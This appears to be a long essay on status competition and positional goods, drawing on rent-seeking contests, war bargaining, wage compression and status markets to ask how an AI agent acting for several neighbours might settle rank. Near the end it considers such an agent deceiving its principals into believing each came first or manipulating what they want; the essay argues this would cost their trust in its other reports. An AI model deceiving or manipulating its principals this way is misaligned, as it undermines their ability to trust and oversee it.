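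*The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* sets out a more general version, in which a rival's chance depends on their spending raised to a power R. When R is small, outspending someone hardly helps. Two rivals competing for a prize worth V each spend RV/4 as long as R is no more than 2. Together they spend a tenth of the prize when R is 0.2, half when it is 1, and all of it when it is 2. By the same formula, they would spend one and a half times the prize when R is 3, and early writers on contests thought this might happen. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, proved that it doesn't happen in any equilibrium, because a rival who expected a net loss would do better to spend nothing.

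People in a laboratory behave roughly as the model predicts. In an experiment that Millner and Pratt published in 1989, players spent 56% of the prize's value competing for it when R was 1, a little more than the predicted half, and 84% when R was 3.

Spending is a loss only to people who want something besides rank. If Ana and Ben cared only about who ranked higher, a contest that left them both penniless would be no worse for them than a coin toss, so they would gain nothing by settling. The loss also shrinks if they compare what they have left. With an alpha of 0.8, if each spends 25, each loses only 25 − 20 = 5, because neither falls behind the other. But Ana has as much reason to spend as before, because her own spending still costs her the full amount.

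### Spending more to stay in the same place

Hirsch compared wasteful competition for positional goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better. Shaharit's *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2012), an essay on his book, adds that many of the crowd end up with sore ankles. In Frank's example, when some job candidates buy expensive suits, the others have to match them or risk making a worse impression. Once everyone has a better suit, each candidate's chance of getting the job is the same as before.

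Hopkins and Kornienko (2004), in *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, extend this to a whole society. In their model, people care about what they consume and about their rank in the consumption of one visible good, such as houses. In equilibrium, each person spends an inefficiently high amount on it. If the society gets richer, almost everyone spends more on the visible good, and people are worse off at each level of income. Someone whose income stays the same has more neighbours who can afford a bigger house, so she has to spend more or fall in the ranking.

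Growth raises most people's incomes, so it doesn't make everyone worse off, but a higher income doesn't always make up for the extra competition. In *Status, Affluence, and Inequality*, Hopkins and Kornienko compare people who hold the same rank before and after a change in incomes. When the poorest people get more, they are better off, but they also compete harder with those above them. People in the middle can end up worse off even if their own incomes have risen.

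These are theoretical results, and they depend on how much people care about rank. If they hold even roughly, delegates that made their principals richer without settling the ranking would waste part of the gain on bigger houses. A merged agent could make all the houses smaller and leave them in the same order. In *Cardinal Sins?*, Hopkins works out the best pattern of spending for a society like this. If people are rivalrous, it leaves everyone better off than uncoordinated competition does. If they dislike inequality, it makes the rich worse off. So in this model, a plan that suits everyone is easier to find among rivals than among people who dislike inequality.

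### Is it ever rational to fight over a prize that nobody can split?

Political scientists face the same puzzle about war, since both sides would be better off reaching the same result without the destruction. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two people who can agree on how to split $100 or go to war over it. War costs each person $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each on average. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

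But a throne can't be divided, and the Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would be king of Spain. Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could in principle make war rational, but he doubted that this explained many wars, because states can usually pay each other, bring in another issue, take turns or draw lots. He noted that Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars between families by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. He thought that probably nobody had considered letting the two candidates for the Spanish throne take turns, and that the idea would have broken too many conventions to work.

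Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that an indivisible prize can't explain war even in principle. Suppose one side has a 60% chance of winning a territory that nobody can divide, and fighting would destroy a fifth of its value. If the whole territory is worth 1, war is worth 0.48 to the stronger side and 0.32 to the weaker one. Drawing lots with the same odds is worth 0.60 and 0.40. Both sides do better, even if they enjoy taking risks, because the draw gives them the same chances as war without destroying any of the territory's value.

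Powell concludes that the real obstacle is commitment, because the loser of the draw may refuse to accept the result. If both sides expect this, they have no reason to draw. He compares the draw to binding arbitration, which saves two firms the cost of going to court only if the loser can't go to court anyway.

Commitment is hardest when the balance of power is changing. Suppose Ana has a 60% chance of beating Ben today, but Ben is getting richer and her chance will soon be 30%. Suppose again that fighting destroys a fifth of the value. If she fights now, she can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of what the top place is worth to her. If she waits, Ben could demand at least the 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 he would get by fighting, leaving her at most 0.44. Ben would like to promise her more than that in return for peace, but she knows he could break the promise once he was stronger. If they will enjoy the top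 place for many years, she does better to fight now. In this example, Ana would rather wait if her chance were going to fall by less than 25 points.

A merger solves this problem for everything the delegates control, if they hand it over before the draw, as with a lottery over the weights. Ben then has no separate resources to fight with, and the merged agent has no reason to break the deal, because its joint utility function already includes the terms.

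The solution is less complete for whatever the principals keep. Ben can still use his charm and his own working hours to win people's admiration. If he has also kept the right to take his resources back, he can contest the ranking again whenever his prospects improve. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, adds that a compromise made at the start lasts only if the agents keep the same goals as they learn and change. He thinks this would be very hard to guarantee over long periods, especially among agents too far apart to stay in touch.

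### On what terms?

Ana's delegate may prefer a coin toss to a fight she would probably win, because a coin toss saves her what she would spend on fighting. Suppose the top place is worth 100 to her but only 50 to Ben. In the simplest version of Tullock's contest, she would spend about 22 and Ben about 11, and she would win two times out of three. After subtracting this spending, she could expect to gain about 44 and he could expect about 6. So both would prefer a coin toss, or any other draw that gave Ana between a 44% and an 89% chance of the top place.

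It also includes a draw that gives Ana the same two-in-three chance she would have in a fight. Tomasik suggests settling conflicts between people with different values in this way, with odds that match each side's chance of winning. Each side then keeps exactly what it would have used up in the fight. He admits that the rule amounts to "might makes right", but sees no way around it, since a side won't agree to a settlement if it would do better by fighting.

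The two sides may disagree about who would win. If each of Fearon's two people were sure of victory, each would expect $80 from war, and no division of $100 would satisfy both. A deal is still possible if they are only slightly overconfident. Suppose Ana and Ben would each lose 25 by fighting, and each values the top place at 100. If each believes they have a 70% chance of winning, each expects 45 from fighting, so both prefer a coin toss worth 50. If each believes they have an 80% chance, each expects 55, and no draw can satisfy both. Fearon argues that fully rational opponents with the same information should agree on the odds. Any disagreement between them must then come from information that only one side has, and both sides have a reason to bluff. Delegates that could show each other their evidence would have less room to bluff.

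Disagreements like this may explain why people rarely settle such contests now. In 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that charities for and against gun control should cancel some of their spending and give the money to a cause both supported. Tomasik quotes the proposal and suggests several reasons why nothing like it has caught on. Each side may think its own money does more good, and the less effective side may not want to admit otherwise by cancelling more than a dollar for each dollar the other side cancels. Donors may also be giving to show which side they are on, without much hope of changing the policy.

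Matching the odds to strength also gives both sides a reason to build up their strength before they settle. If Ana and Ben know that their spending on the day of the merger will determine the odds, they are back in Tullock's contest and will waste 50 between them. The agreement could avoid this by basing the odds on their strength at a past date.

The simplest such rule is to preserve the existing ranking. One reply to Goetz's essay on friendly AI proposed that an AI should satisfy everyone's other goals as fully as possible but leave everyone's rank unchanged. The idea was that people of high status might have to cooperate for anyone to build such an AI, and they would have little reason to help if they would lose their position. Under this rule, nobody could improve their odds by spending more before the merger, and the people at the top would face no risk.

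People given a lower place would lose their chance of rising. If Ben has one evenly matched rival, he can expect 25 from a contest, so accepting second place for certain leaves him 25 worse off. With ten evenly matched rivals, each can expect only 1, because the fight would use up nearly everything they could hope to win. They would then lose very little by accepting a lower place, and a small payment or a small share in the other benefits of merging would be enough to make up for it. Existing rank also depends partly on luck and inheritance, so people who think the present order unjust may object to keeping it even if doing so leaves them better off.

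The agent might do better not to rank people at all. In a model by Xiao (2024), people buy levels of a positional good and differ in how much they value it. After paying, buyers gain most from all having the same level if hardly anyone values rank far more than the rest do, and from a full ranking if there is a long tail of people who value it very highly. A delegate that knew only the average alpha of its street therefore could not tell whether a tie or a ranking would be better.

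### Places that count only if someone wins them

Some people would not want a rank they had won in a lottery. Ana may want to be the best chess player on her street, and a certificate from a merged agent would mean nothing to her if she had never beaten Ben. Competing isn't just wasted effort in such cases, because the achievement is part of what the person wants.

Suppose the place is worth 100 to each of two rivals if they win it by their own efforts, and a fraction *s* of that if they win it by lottery. The lottery is then worth 50*s* to each and the contest is worth 25, so they prefer the lottery only if *s* is above one half. With ten rivals, the lottery is better if *s* is above one tenth, because the contest wastes more of the place's value.

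But a merged agent has a third option, to hold the contest and limit the spending. If neither Ana nor Ben may spend more than 5, both will spend 5, and each can expect 50 − 5 = 45. The winner still gets the full satisfaction of winning. Sport already has limits like this. Boxers accept rounds and weight classes, and most would probably say the winner has really won.

Ana and Ben also have to compete themselves. If Ana's delegate beats Ben's at chess, Ana has achieved nothing, just as if she had paid someone to run a marathon for her. One agent acting for both neighbours can set up the board and enforce the rules, so their rivalry gives their delegates nothing to fight over.

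Some people take pride in what others achieve for them, as racehorse owners do, and some principals may want to own the cleverest delegate in the street. A merged agent could build one player for Ana and another for Ben and have them compete, each trying as hard as it can within the rules. The competition would be staged, because neither player could touch the other's resources and the agent running the game would be serving both neighbours.

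An agreement can't satisfy someone who values a victory only when the fight had no limits and the loser fought with everything he had. If Ana wants that kind of victory over Ben, she can't get it without his help even by fighting, since he can always concede. But if she refuses to merge so that she can keep fighting him, their delegates really are competing.

### Contests worth keeping

Fearon argues that war always wastes something unless the sides enjoy fighting for its own sake. States rarely do, but people often enjoy competing with their neighbours over gardens or quiz scores. A merged agent would have no reason to stop such contests, and the delegates would not disagree about allowing them.

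In Tullock's model, making a contest cheaper doesn't reduce the waste. Suppose capable delegates halve the price of whatever helps people win, such as flattering publicity. Each rival then buys twice as much, and two rivals still spend half the prize's value between them. Contests over a given prize waste less when something limits the effort, when outspending a rival doesn't help much, or when the players enjoy the effort itself. So people shouldn't expect AI to make status contests harmless just by making them easy to enter.

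Contests may also be worth having for their effects on everyone else. Congleton (1989), in *Efficient status seeking*, looked at the *externalities* of status games, meaning their effects on people outside the game. If neighbours compete over who gives the most to the hospital, its patients benefit more than if they compete over who has the tallest hedge. Henderson, in *Some status games are worth playing*, takes up Congleton's question and defends even luxury spending, because he would rather have ambitious people chase fancy cars than police what others think.

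Two recent economics papers model which kind of status contest people end up in. In *The Importance of Social Status in a Rent-Seeking Society* (2024), people can win status through work that creates wealth or through a contest that only moves wealth around. The effect of status becoming more important depends on the number of contestants, how secure their property is, and how much productive work they give up by competing. *Polycentric status contests* (2026) predicts that markets tend to turn the most damaging status competitions into more beneficial competitions for prestige, and argues that governments often do the opposite by propping up a single hierarchy.

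A merged agent could encourage the useful contests and discourage the others, but it would need them less than a market does. Rivalry is useful mainly because it gets people to do work they would otherwise leave undone. An agent that already serves the whole street will pay for the hospital because the patients are among its principals, without anyone having to outbid anyone else. The case for rivalry is stronger for things that people value because a person made them, such as music or a painting. If musicians play better when they compete, their audience has a reason to want the competition to continue. The agent would stage that competition too, for the audience as well as the players.

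### People outside the merger

A settlement binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose Ana has won the draw for the top place, and then Carla moves onto the street. Carla wants the top place too, and her delegate hasn't agreed to any settlement. The merged agent now has to compete with Carla's delegate to defend Ana's place, and Carla has resources of her own.

Both sides would still prefer a draw to a contest. But if the merged agent offers Carla a draw, Ana might lose what she has already won, and each further newcomer would make her win worth a little less. Ana and Ben could allow for this by deciding in advance how to treat newcomers. For example, they could hold a new draw every ten years, open to anyone in the street who joined the merger.

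Some people who could join at the start may also prefer to stay out. Suppose that nine of ten rivals merge and draw lots among themselves, and that the merged agent then fights for whoever won. The contest now has only two sides, so the outsider can expect 25, compared with 10 from a fair draw among all ten. The other nine share an expected 25, less than 3 each. All ten would prefer a draw that included everyone to a ten-way contest, which is worth 1 to each, but each would most like to be the only one who stayed out.

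Starting with a small merger doesn't help. If only two of the ten merge, nine sides are left, each with an expected gain of about 1.2. The pair has to split its gain, so each of them does worse than before.

These figures assume that an agent acting for nine people can't buy influence more cheaply than an outsider can. If it could, staying out would be less attractive. The delegates could also agree that the merger takes effect only if all ten sign, so anyone who refused would face nine separate rivals and expect 1 instead of 25. That works for people who are there to sign, but newcomers like Carla can't sign before they arrive. If their delegates are weak at first but growing fast, the merged agent has the same reason to act early that Ana had when Ben was getting richer.

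## Can rank be traded, or can there be enough rankings for everyone?

A coin toss for the top place uses up no resources, but it may give the place to the neighbour who wants it less. Suppose again that the place is worth 100 to Ana and 50 to Ben. The toss gives her an expected 50 and him an expected 25. If she instead pays him 35 to accept the lower place, she is left with 65 and he has 35, so both do better. But this works only if Ana has something that Ben wants. The neighbours could also stop competing for the same place, if Ana were content to be the best chess player in the street and Ben the best gardener.

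### Rank as part of a wage

Robert Frank, whose definition of positional goods most economists follow, thought that people already buy and sell rank when they choose where to work. His book *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) tries to explain why pay within a firm varies less than productivity. Standard theory says that firms in competitive labour markets pay workers the value of what they add to output. Henderson's summary of the book, *Status Over Money, Money Over Status*, describes a worker worth $500,000 a year to a firm who earns $350,000. A rival could hire this person for $400,000 and gain $100,000. Other firms could then outbid the rival until the salary reached $500,000, but this often doesn't happen.

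Frank argues that workers care how they rank among their colleagues. Some people in a firm can enjoy a high rank only if others accept a low one. Low-ranked workers stay because the firm pays them a little more than they produce, while high-ranked workers accept less than they produce because they like being on top. In *Robert Frank, Status, and Income Redistribution*, Friedman writes that a less productive worker contributes more than his output because he raises the rank of everyone above him.

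Suppose Ana produces 100 and Ben produces 60, and each could earn that much in a firm where everyone was equally good. Ana would give up 15 to be the best in her firm, and Ben would want 5 extra to put up with being the worst. A firm that hires both can pay Ana 90 and Ben 70, which adds up to the 160 they produce. Both are better off, because the job, including its rank, is worth 105 to Ana and 65 to Ben. Ana produces 67% more than Ben but earns only 29% more.

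If Ben needed more than 15 to accept being the worst, no pair of wages would suit both, and they would work for different firms. So the trade depends on people caring about rank to different degrees. Frank (1984) used an example in *Interdependent Preferences and the Competitive Wage Structure* to show that this hidden market can leave some people better off, and nobody worse off, than paying everyone exactly what they produce.

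### Do firms really pay this way?

Some of Frank's evidence came from universities. At the University of Michigan in 1983–84, the best-paid economist earned only a little more than twice as much as the worst-paid, although economists differ enormously in what they publish. The economist David Henderson, in an essay excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *David Henderson on Robert Frank* (2007), objects that Michigan is a government institution, so its salaries are a poor test of a theory about markets. He adds that universities also reward their stars with less teaching and more research money. Frank explained the research money by arguing that colleagues resent a big salary more than a big grant, which would make grants a way to reward people without widening the visible gap in income.

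Pay at the top of American business then rose steeply. Frank told Congress in 2007 that the norm against poaching other firms' managers had begun to break down. That norm may therefore have kept pay flat earlier, and concern for rank may have mattered less than Frank had thought.

Klinedinst (1991), in *Are CEO's paid their marginal product?*, looked at 143 chief executives of large American companies. Return on shareholders' equity averaged 38% in the 25 cases with the highest returns and −7.5% in the 25 with the lowest. Salaries and bonuses were only about 28% higher in the first group, the kind of compression Frank predicted, but long-term pay, such as stock options, was almost four times as high. Chief executives also earned over 44 times as much as engineers in 1988, compared with about 19 times in 1960. Klinedinst concluded that the compression probably disappears when top managers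 are compared with other staff. This isn't a clean test, because a company's returns depend on much besides its chief executive, and a powerful executive may be able to influence his own pay.

The largest test, Cardoso's *Big fish in small pond or small fish in big pond?* (2007), uses Portuguese records on 1.8 million workers from 1991 to 2000 and follows the same people over time to allow for differences in ability. If workers gave up pay for rank, those ranked higher in a firm should have earned less than they otherwise could. Instead, moving up ten percentage points in a firm's ranking went with 5% to 6% more pay. But Cardoso measured rank by pay. A raise tends to move a worker up the firm's ranking, so rank and pay would rise together even if the worker could have earned still more among stronger colleagues. The result doesn't support Frank, but it is weaker evidence against him than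 the sample size suggests.

Cardoso also ranked workers by the public prestige of their occupations, which doesn't depend on their own pay. People in prestigious occupations earned more everywhere, but their advantage was smaller in firms with a wide mix of occupations. She estimates that ten extra points of prestige cost a worker 0.7% of her pay in a firm with little variety and 1.6% in one with a lot. She reads this as the price people pay to rank high among people of unequal prestige, and suggests that they care more about status that outsiders recognise than about rank that only colleagues know.

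### A market for status

In Frank's theory the price of rank is hidden in wages. Becker, Murphy and Werning (2003), in *The Equilibrium Distribution of Income and the Market for Status*, give it an open price. Their model has a fixed set of positions, from low status to high, and someone with income y chooses consumption c and a position s so that

c + P(s) = y

where P(s) is the price of position s. The price of moving up a small step settles at

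P′(s) = uₛ/u꜀

where uₛ is the extra utility from a slightly higher position and u꜀ is the extra utility from a little more consumption. In other words, the step costs exactly as much consumption as the person who takes it would give up for it. Richer people end up in higher positions.

Nobody runs such a market openly, but Becker and colleagues show that trade in a good like gold or diamonds could have the same effect. Suppose the good has no other use, nobody can make more of it, and whoever owns more ranks higher. People then buy status by buying the good, and what they spend goes to its previous owners, so the competition wastes nothing. If people could manufacture the good, they would waste labour and materials making it, as rivals waste resources in Tullock's contest. A merged agent could create such a good by issuing a fixed number of tokens for its principals to trade, provided that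 they cared who had the most.

The model also assumes that status makes consumption more enjoyable, because high-status people have access to clubs and friends that others don't. Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 units of comforts between them, and a person with c units gets a utility of √c with the lower rank and 2√c with the higher rank. The table compares three ways of deciding who ranks higher.

| | Comforts at the top | Comforts at the bottom | Utility at the top | Utility at the bottom | Average |
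|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one on top pays until both are equally well off | 20 | 80 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Equal comforts, coin toss for rank | 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 10.6 |
| Coin toss for rank and most of the comforts | 80 | 20 | 17.9 | 4.5 | 11.2 |

Before the toss, both neighbours prefer the last arrangement, in which the loser gets both the lower place and less comfort. A merged agent that weighted them equally would choose it too. Becker and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which people who start with similar incomes gamble until the market reaches the distribution that a planner maximising total utility would choose.

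This depends heavily on the assumption that comforts are worth more to people at the top. If they are worth more at the bottom, as a consolation, the best lottery gives the winner the higher place and fewer comforts. The match with the planner also fails if rank follows automatically from income, because anyone who rises by gambling then pushes others down without compensating them.

### What Ana has to be able to pay

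Ana can buy a higher place from Ben if she can give him something that he values more than the place he loses and that she values less than the place she gains. Suppose the higher place adds h to a person's utility and each unit of comforts adds m. Ana will offer up to her h/m units of comforts, and Ben will accept any amount above his h/m, so they can trade whenever her ratio is larger than his. Rescaling either person's utility doesn't change this condition, because that person's h and m change by the same factor.

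A person may have the higher ratio because they care more about rank or because they care less about comforts. Suppose the place adds 10 to either neighbour's utility, but one more unit of comforts adds only 0.1 for Ana, who is rich, and 1 for Ben, who is poor. Ana will pay up to 100 units for the place and Ben will accept anything above 10, although neither cares more about rank. So a market in rank will tend to put the rich on top, just as Donald Hirsch expected the rich to get most of the road vouchers.

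If most people are like the Californian employees, who minded earning less than their colleagues but were no happier earning more than them, Ben will usually ask for more than Ana would offer. The neighbours would then do better to stay equal in rank, or to spend time with people of their own rank.

### Can rank be bought when everyone has everything?

The least Ben would accept for the higher place depends on how much he still wants other things. If the higher place adds 1 to his utility, the table shows this amount as he gets richer, under three assumptions about his other wants. In the first, every extra unit of comfort adds 0.05 to his utility, however much he has. In the second, his utility from c units of comfort is √c. In the third, his wants run out, and with c units he can gain only 500/c more utility. At 100 units, one more is worth about the same to him in all three cases.

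| Comforts Ben already has | Wants that grow with resources | Wants that slow down | Wants that run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 21 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 201 | no price is enough |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 2,001 | no price is enough |

The rise in the second case fits the formula of Becker and colleagues. As people consume more, each extra unit is worth less to them, while the supply of high positions stays the same, so status gets more expensive. The higher price alone doesn't stop the trade. If Ana is as rich as Ben and extra consumption loses value for her in the same way, but she values the place twice as much as he does, she will pay up to 36, 396 or 3,996, which is always more than he asks.

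In the third case, trade stops well before Ben has everything. Once he has 10,000 units, more comforts could add at most 0.05 to his utility, which can't make up for a place worth 1. If Ana is satiated too, she would gladly give him everything she owns, but he has no use for it either. The only options left are a random draw, a tie or a fight.

People may never reach this point. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers how people with different values might share a very rich future. In a summary, co-author Will MacAskill says people could have selfish wants that grow almost in proportion to their resources, such as collecting galaxies like stamps. He notes that billionaires give barely a larger share of their wealth to charity than the middle class does. Trammell's argument about new inventions also supports this, since people who keep finding new things to want can still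 be compensated.

MacAskill doubts that groups with such wants will gain much by trading with each other. If a galaxy is worth as much to one side as to the other, handing one over produces no net gain. Rank is an exception if people differ in how many galaxies they would give for it. If Ana would give three galaxies for Ben's place and Ben would accept one, both gain if she gives him two. But if Ben wants galaxies to have more than Ana, each one she gives him shifts the difference between their holdings by two in his favor, and she may lose the place she is trying to get.

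Even if Ben has all the goods he wants for himself, he may still want things for other people, such as a better hospital, and Ana could offer to help with that in exchange for ranking above him. He may also not mind ranking below her, in which case she doesn't need to offer him anything. If rank is the only thing both neighbours still want, they can trade one ranking for another. For example, Ana can leave the garden show to Ben if he leaves the chess tournament to her.

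### A first place for everyone

Robert Nozick discussed this possibility in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people judge themselves by how they differ from others. Nobody takes pride in having an opposable thumb, because everyone else has one too. In one of his examples, a man in an isolated mountain village can make 15 basketball shots out of 150, while each of his neighbours makes one. He and his neighbours think he is very good until the professional star Jerry West visits.

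Nozick inferred that equalising wealth or authority would not equalise self-esteem, because people would care more about other differences, such as looks or intelligence. He thought a society could best avoid large gaps in self-esteem if its members disagreed about which abilities mattered. People with different strengths could then each do well by a standard that they and some others took seriously.

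Gwern, in *The Melancholy of Subculture Society*, makes a similar case for hobby groups and online communities. He argues that if the whole world shared one culture in which status depended only on how much money people had earned, the average person would be miserable, because being a good cook or pianist wouldn't raise anyone's status. Someone who joins the English Wikipedia's editors competes with a few thousand people instead of 300 million. Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who found in work with gang members in Oakland that people were less likely to fight when they belonged to several overlapping hierarchies.

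Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and a fourth neighbour, Dan, are equally good at chess and gardening. Being first in a pursuit is worth 10 and any other place is worth nothing. If all four play chess, one of them is first, and each can expect 2.5. If two play chess and two garden, two of them are first, and each can expect 5. Nobody has a reason to switch, because a gardener who took up chess would have one chance in three of winning and could expect only 3.3.

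Separate pursuits also reduce the share of the prizes' value that is wasted on competing. In Tullock's contest, four rivals for one place worth 10 spend 7.5 in total, which leaves 2.5. If they split into two pairs, each competing for its own place worth 10, they spend 10 in total, which leaves 10 of the 20.

If everyone cared equally about every pursuit, adding more rankings wouldn't help. Each first place would still come at the expense of those who lost it, and the sum of constant-sum contests is also constant-sum. The neighbours gain because each cares more about their own pursuit than the people they beat do. Ana can come last in gardening without minding. For this to work for everyone, winning a small ranking has to matter as much to the winner as winning a big one would have, and people have to be able to keep inventing new pursuits.

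Someone also has to come second in each ranking. If Dan always loses to Carla at gardening and cares only about winning, he will leave, and she will have no one to outrank. He is more likely to stay if he likes gardening for its own sake. People also have limited time to compete in several rankings. Gwern notes that those who try to succeed both in a subculture and in ordinary society usually take on the burdens of both and excel in neither.

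### Do people rank the rankings?

Now suppose everyone in the street admires chess more than gardening, so being the best gardener is worth only 4. Each of the two gardeners can expect 2, but could expect 3.3 by taking up chess, so one of them switches. If being first counts even with nobody to beat, the remaining gardener stays and gets 4. If it doesn't, he also takes up chess, where he can expect 2.5, and the street is back to one ranking with one first place. When everyone is equally able, the even split lasts only if being the best gardener is worth at least two thirds as much as being the best chess player.

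A merged agent could pay the gardeners to stay, much as Frank's firms pay their lowest-ranked workers, but only while people still want more comforts.

People may care about an overall ranking as well as the one in their own pursuit. If four pursuits each have a different winner and nobody compares pursuits, the four first places are worth 10 each, or 40 in total. If half of what people care about is who comes first in the whole street, the total falls to 25, because only one person can win that half. If they care only about the street ranking, the total is 10, the same as with a single pursuit.

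People do agree about rank, at least for occupations. The sociologist Donald Treiman, who created one of the prestige scales that Cardoso used, combined surveys from 60 countries and found nearly the same order everywhere, with hardly any disagreement between groups within a population. But someone can agree that surgeons have more prestige than plumbers and still care only about being the best plumber in town. People's choices are better evidence of which rankings they care about. Henderson has met several academics who turned down better-paid permanent posts at middling universities to keep low-paid lecturing jobs at famous ones. They chose a low rank at a famous university over a higher one elsewhere, although they may simply have liked their colleagues.

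There is also evidence that people mostly compare themselves with others in their own group. Friedman argues that if most people gained from others' poverty, Lyndon Johnson's promise to end it should have lost him votes. Friedman's *My Response to Robert Frank's Reply* reproduces Frank's answer that concerns about position are extremely local. Frank cites Bertrand Russell's remark that beggars envy other beggars, not millionaires.

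Local rankings can still affect each other. In a further reply that Friedman published, Frank agreed that poor people don't suffer directly from comparing themselves with the rich, but thought that spending by the rich harms them indirectly through what he called "expenditure cascades". If Carla builds a bigger house, Ben, who compares himself with her, may build one too, and Ana may then spend more to keep up with Ben, even if she has never seen Carla's house. Frank also conceded that workers who are content with their rank at the office may compare incomes at a class reunion.

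Inventing new titles within one ranking is even less promising. Frank described a New York bank where most managers became vice presidents after five years if they avoided offending anyone. An advertising agency with 1,100 employees had 150 vice presidents. It had added 11 senior vice presidents and 11 executive vice presidents to show who ranked above the rest.

Nozick doubted that anyone could create a diversity of standards from the centre. He thought that if a society made a great common effort to stop people caring about some ability, its members would start to rank one another by how much they contributed to the effort. A merged agent that campaigned for gardening might face this problem. It could instead help its principals one at a time, for example by finding Ben a pursuit that suits him and a few people who take it seriously. If too few people want the lower places, it could fill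 them with simulated rivals, though Ben may not feel he has beaten anyone.

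## May a merged agent deceive, change or disregard the wish to rank above others?

Simulated rivals would change only what the neighbours see, not Ana's and Ben's real ranks. A merged agent might also try to change what Ana and Ben want, or disregard it. These options matter most in a very rich future. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which AI has made human labour obsolete and technology can do almost anything people ask. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that even there, not everyone can be first in a contest. In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world.

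An agent could still let each of them believe that his yacht was the longer, or talk one of them into taking up golf.

### A world of one's own

Everyone could rank first if each person lived in a separate simulated world. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* suggests that someone who had tired of bliss could become Napoleon for a century, starting in Corsica in 1769, with little or no memory of an earlier life. Any number of people could do this at once, because each would rule a separate simulated France.

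Whether this would give Ana what she wants depends on whether she wants to be first or to believe that she is. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they chose. A person using it would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, convinced that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, as well as to feel as though we did. Similarly, if Ana wants to be better than Ben at chess, falsely believing that she has beaten him would not fulfil her wish.

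A delegate could measure how much a false belief about rank is worth to its principal. Let being first be worth 1 to Ana and being second 0. Let *f* be the value she puts, before she enters, on a private world in which she wrongly believes that she is first. If she cares only about her actual rank, *f* is 0. If *f* is 0.4 for both neighbours, each prefers a private world to a fight for the real top place, which would leave them 0.25 each in the simplest version of Tullock's contest. But each would prefer a coin toss for the real top place, which has an expected value of 0.5.

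But they can combine the two. If they toss a coin for the real top place and let the loser move into a private world, each can expect (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7. This beats two private worlds whenever *f* is below 1, so simulation does more good when only the loser uses it than when both do. The calculation assumes that Ana would still enjoy outranking a neighbour who had moved into a simulation.

Ben would know what he was choosing, even if he then chose to forget it. His friends might complain of losing him, but nobody would have tricked him. The agent would be deceiving people, however, if it told each neighbour that they had come first. To keep up the lie, it would have to stop them comparing what they were told and make sure that everyone else in the street told the same story. Ana and Ben would also lose their reason to believe its other reports, including those that it was keeping to the terms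 of the merger. And if Ana wants to be first, her delegate can't faithfully agree to an arrangement that only makes her think she is.

Private worlds also came up in an online discussion of how an AI should combine different people's values. One participant thought a reasonable solution would at least give each person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as that person wanted. Another objected that competing for status is a huge part of people's lives, and he didn't see how isolated worlds would work. The first replied that the AI could create any number of people to live in each world, and that groups who agreed on a world could share one.

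Sharing a private world brings the original problem back, since only one of two friends in it can rank first. The participant who proposed private worlds didn't think that people would stop caring about rank in them. When asked to describe a personal utopia, leaving bargaining aside, the same participant included being among the top in things not everyone can have, including high status. So the people created for these worlds would have to fill the lower ranks.

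### Beings made to rank below people

The proposal's one safeguard was that the owner of a private world could not simulate an existing person without that person's consent. The owner could still create a population of low-status people to lord over. The proposal's defender admitted that this could be bad, but preferred it to an AI that wiped everyone out.

If the created people have minds, they have interests of their own. Suppose being on top is worth 10 to Ana, and her world contains 100 people who each lose 0.1 by ranking below her. Their losses cancel her gain, and with more people or larger losses the world does more harm than good. The safeguard also limits what Ana can have if she wants to outrank Ben in particular. A copy of Ben would have to be able to suffer to be much like him, and it would then have the same complaint that Ben would have.

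The designers could make the created people enjoy their low place. Then the total is positive, but one may still think the designers wronged them by making them glad to be looked down on. These people would never complain, so their contentment is little evidence that the designers treated them well.

These beings might also have no one to represent them in a merger. In the same discussion, the defender of private worlds said that only people alive when the AI starts up need to be parties to the bargain, and that if those people want later beings to be treated well, the bargain will reflect this. Someone else pointed out that perhaps most of them will want it, but not all. Ana and Ben could therefore sign a merger that is Pareto-efficient for the two of them but terrible for everyone else in their worlds, because Pareto efficiency depends only on how the parties to the merger fare.

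*Rubber Souls*, a piece by Bjartus Tomas, tries to avoid this with "underpeople" who have no moral worth, perhaps because they aren't conscious. *Everyone can be high status in utopia* defends the idea by arguing that people get their self-worth from comparisons within their social circle, and that evolution seems to have given them only rough cues for recognising a person, since they have treated animals, objects and chatbots as persons. Engineers might then build beings that are even better than other humans at making people feel important. The essay predicts that most people will find this abhorrent at first, but that those at the bottom of the human rankings will try it anyway and get used to it.

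Readers were sceptical. One said we already have such an underclass and call its members machines. Another thought the idea reflected the culture of the people proposing it more than it reflected human nature.

The remark about machines points to the main difficulty. Factory owners don't feel important because they outrank their forklifts, and a chess player who sets a program to a level she always beats doesn't raise her standing at the club. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* suggests that even if AI surpasses humans in art, music and sport, people will probably still enjoy surpassing each other. If losing to a machine doesn't lower a person's rank, beating one probably doesn't raise it.

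Underpeople might do better at providing admiration. Another reader suspected that a need for esteem already draws people to flattering chatbots and AI girlfriends or boyfriends. Someone who wants admiration may get some of it from a machine, much as people enjoy praise from a video game character. That would satisfy a wish for esteem, which is different from a wish to rank above others.

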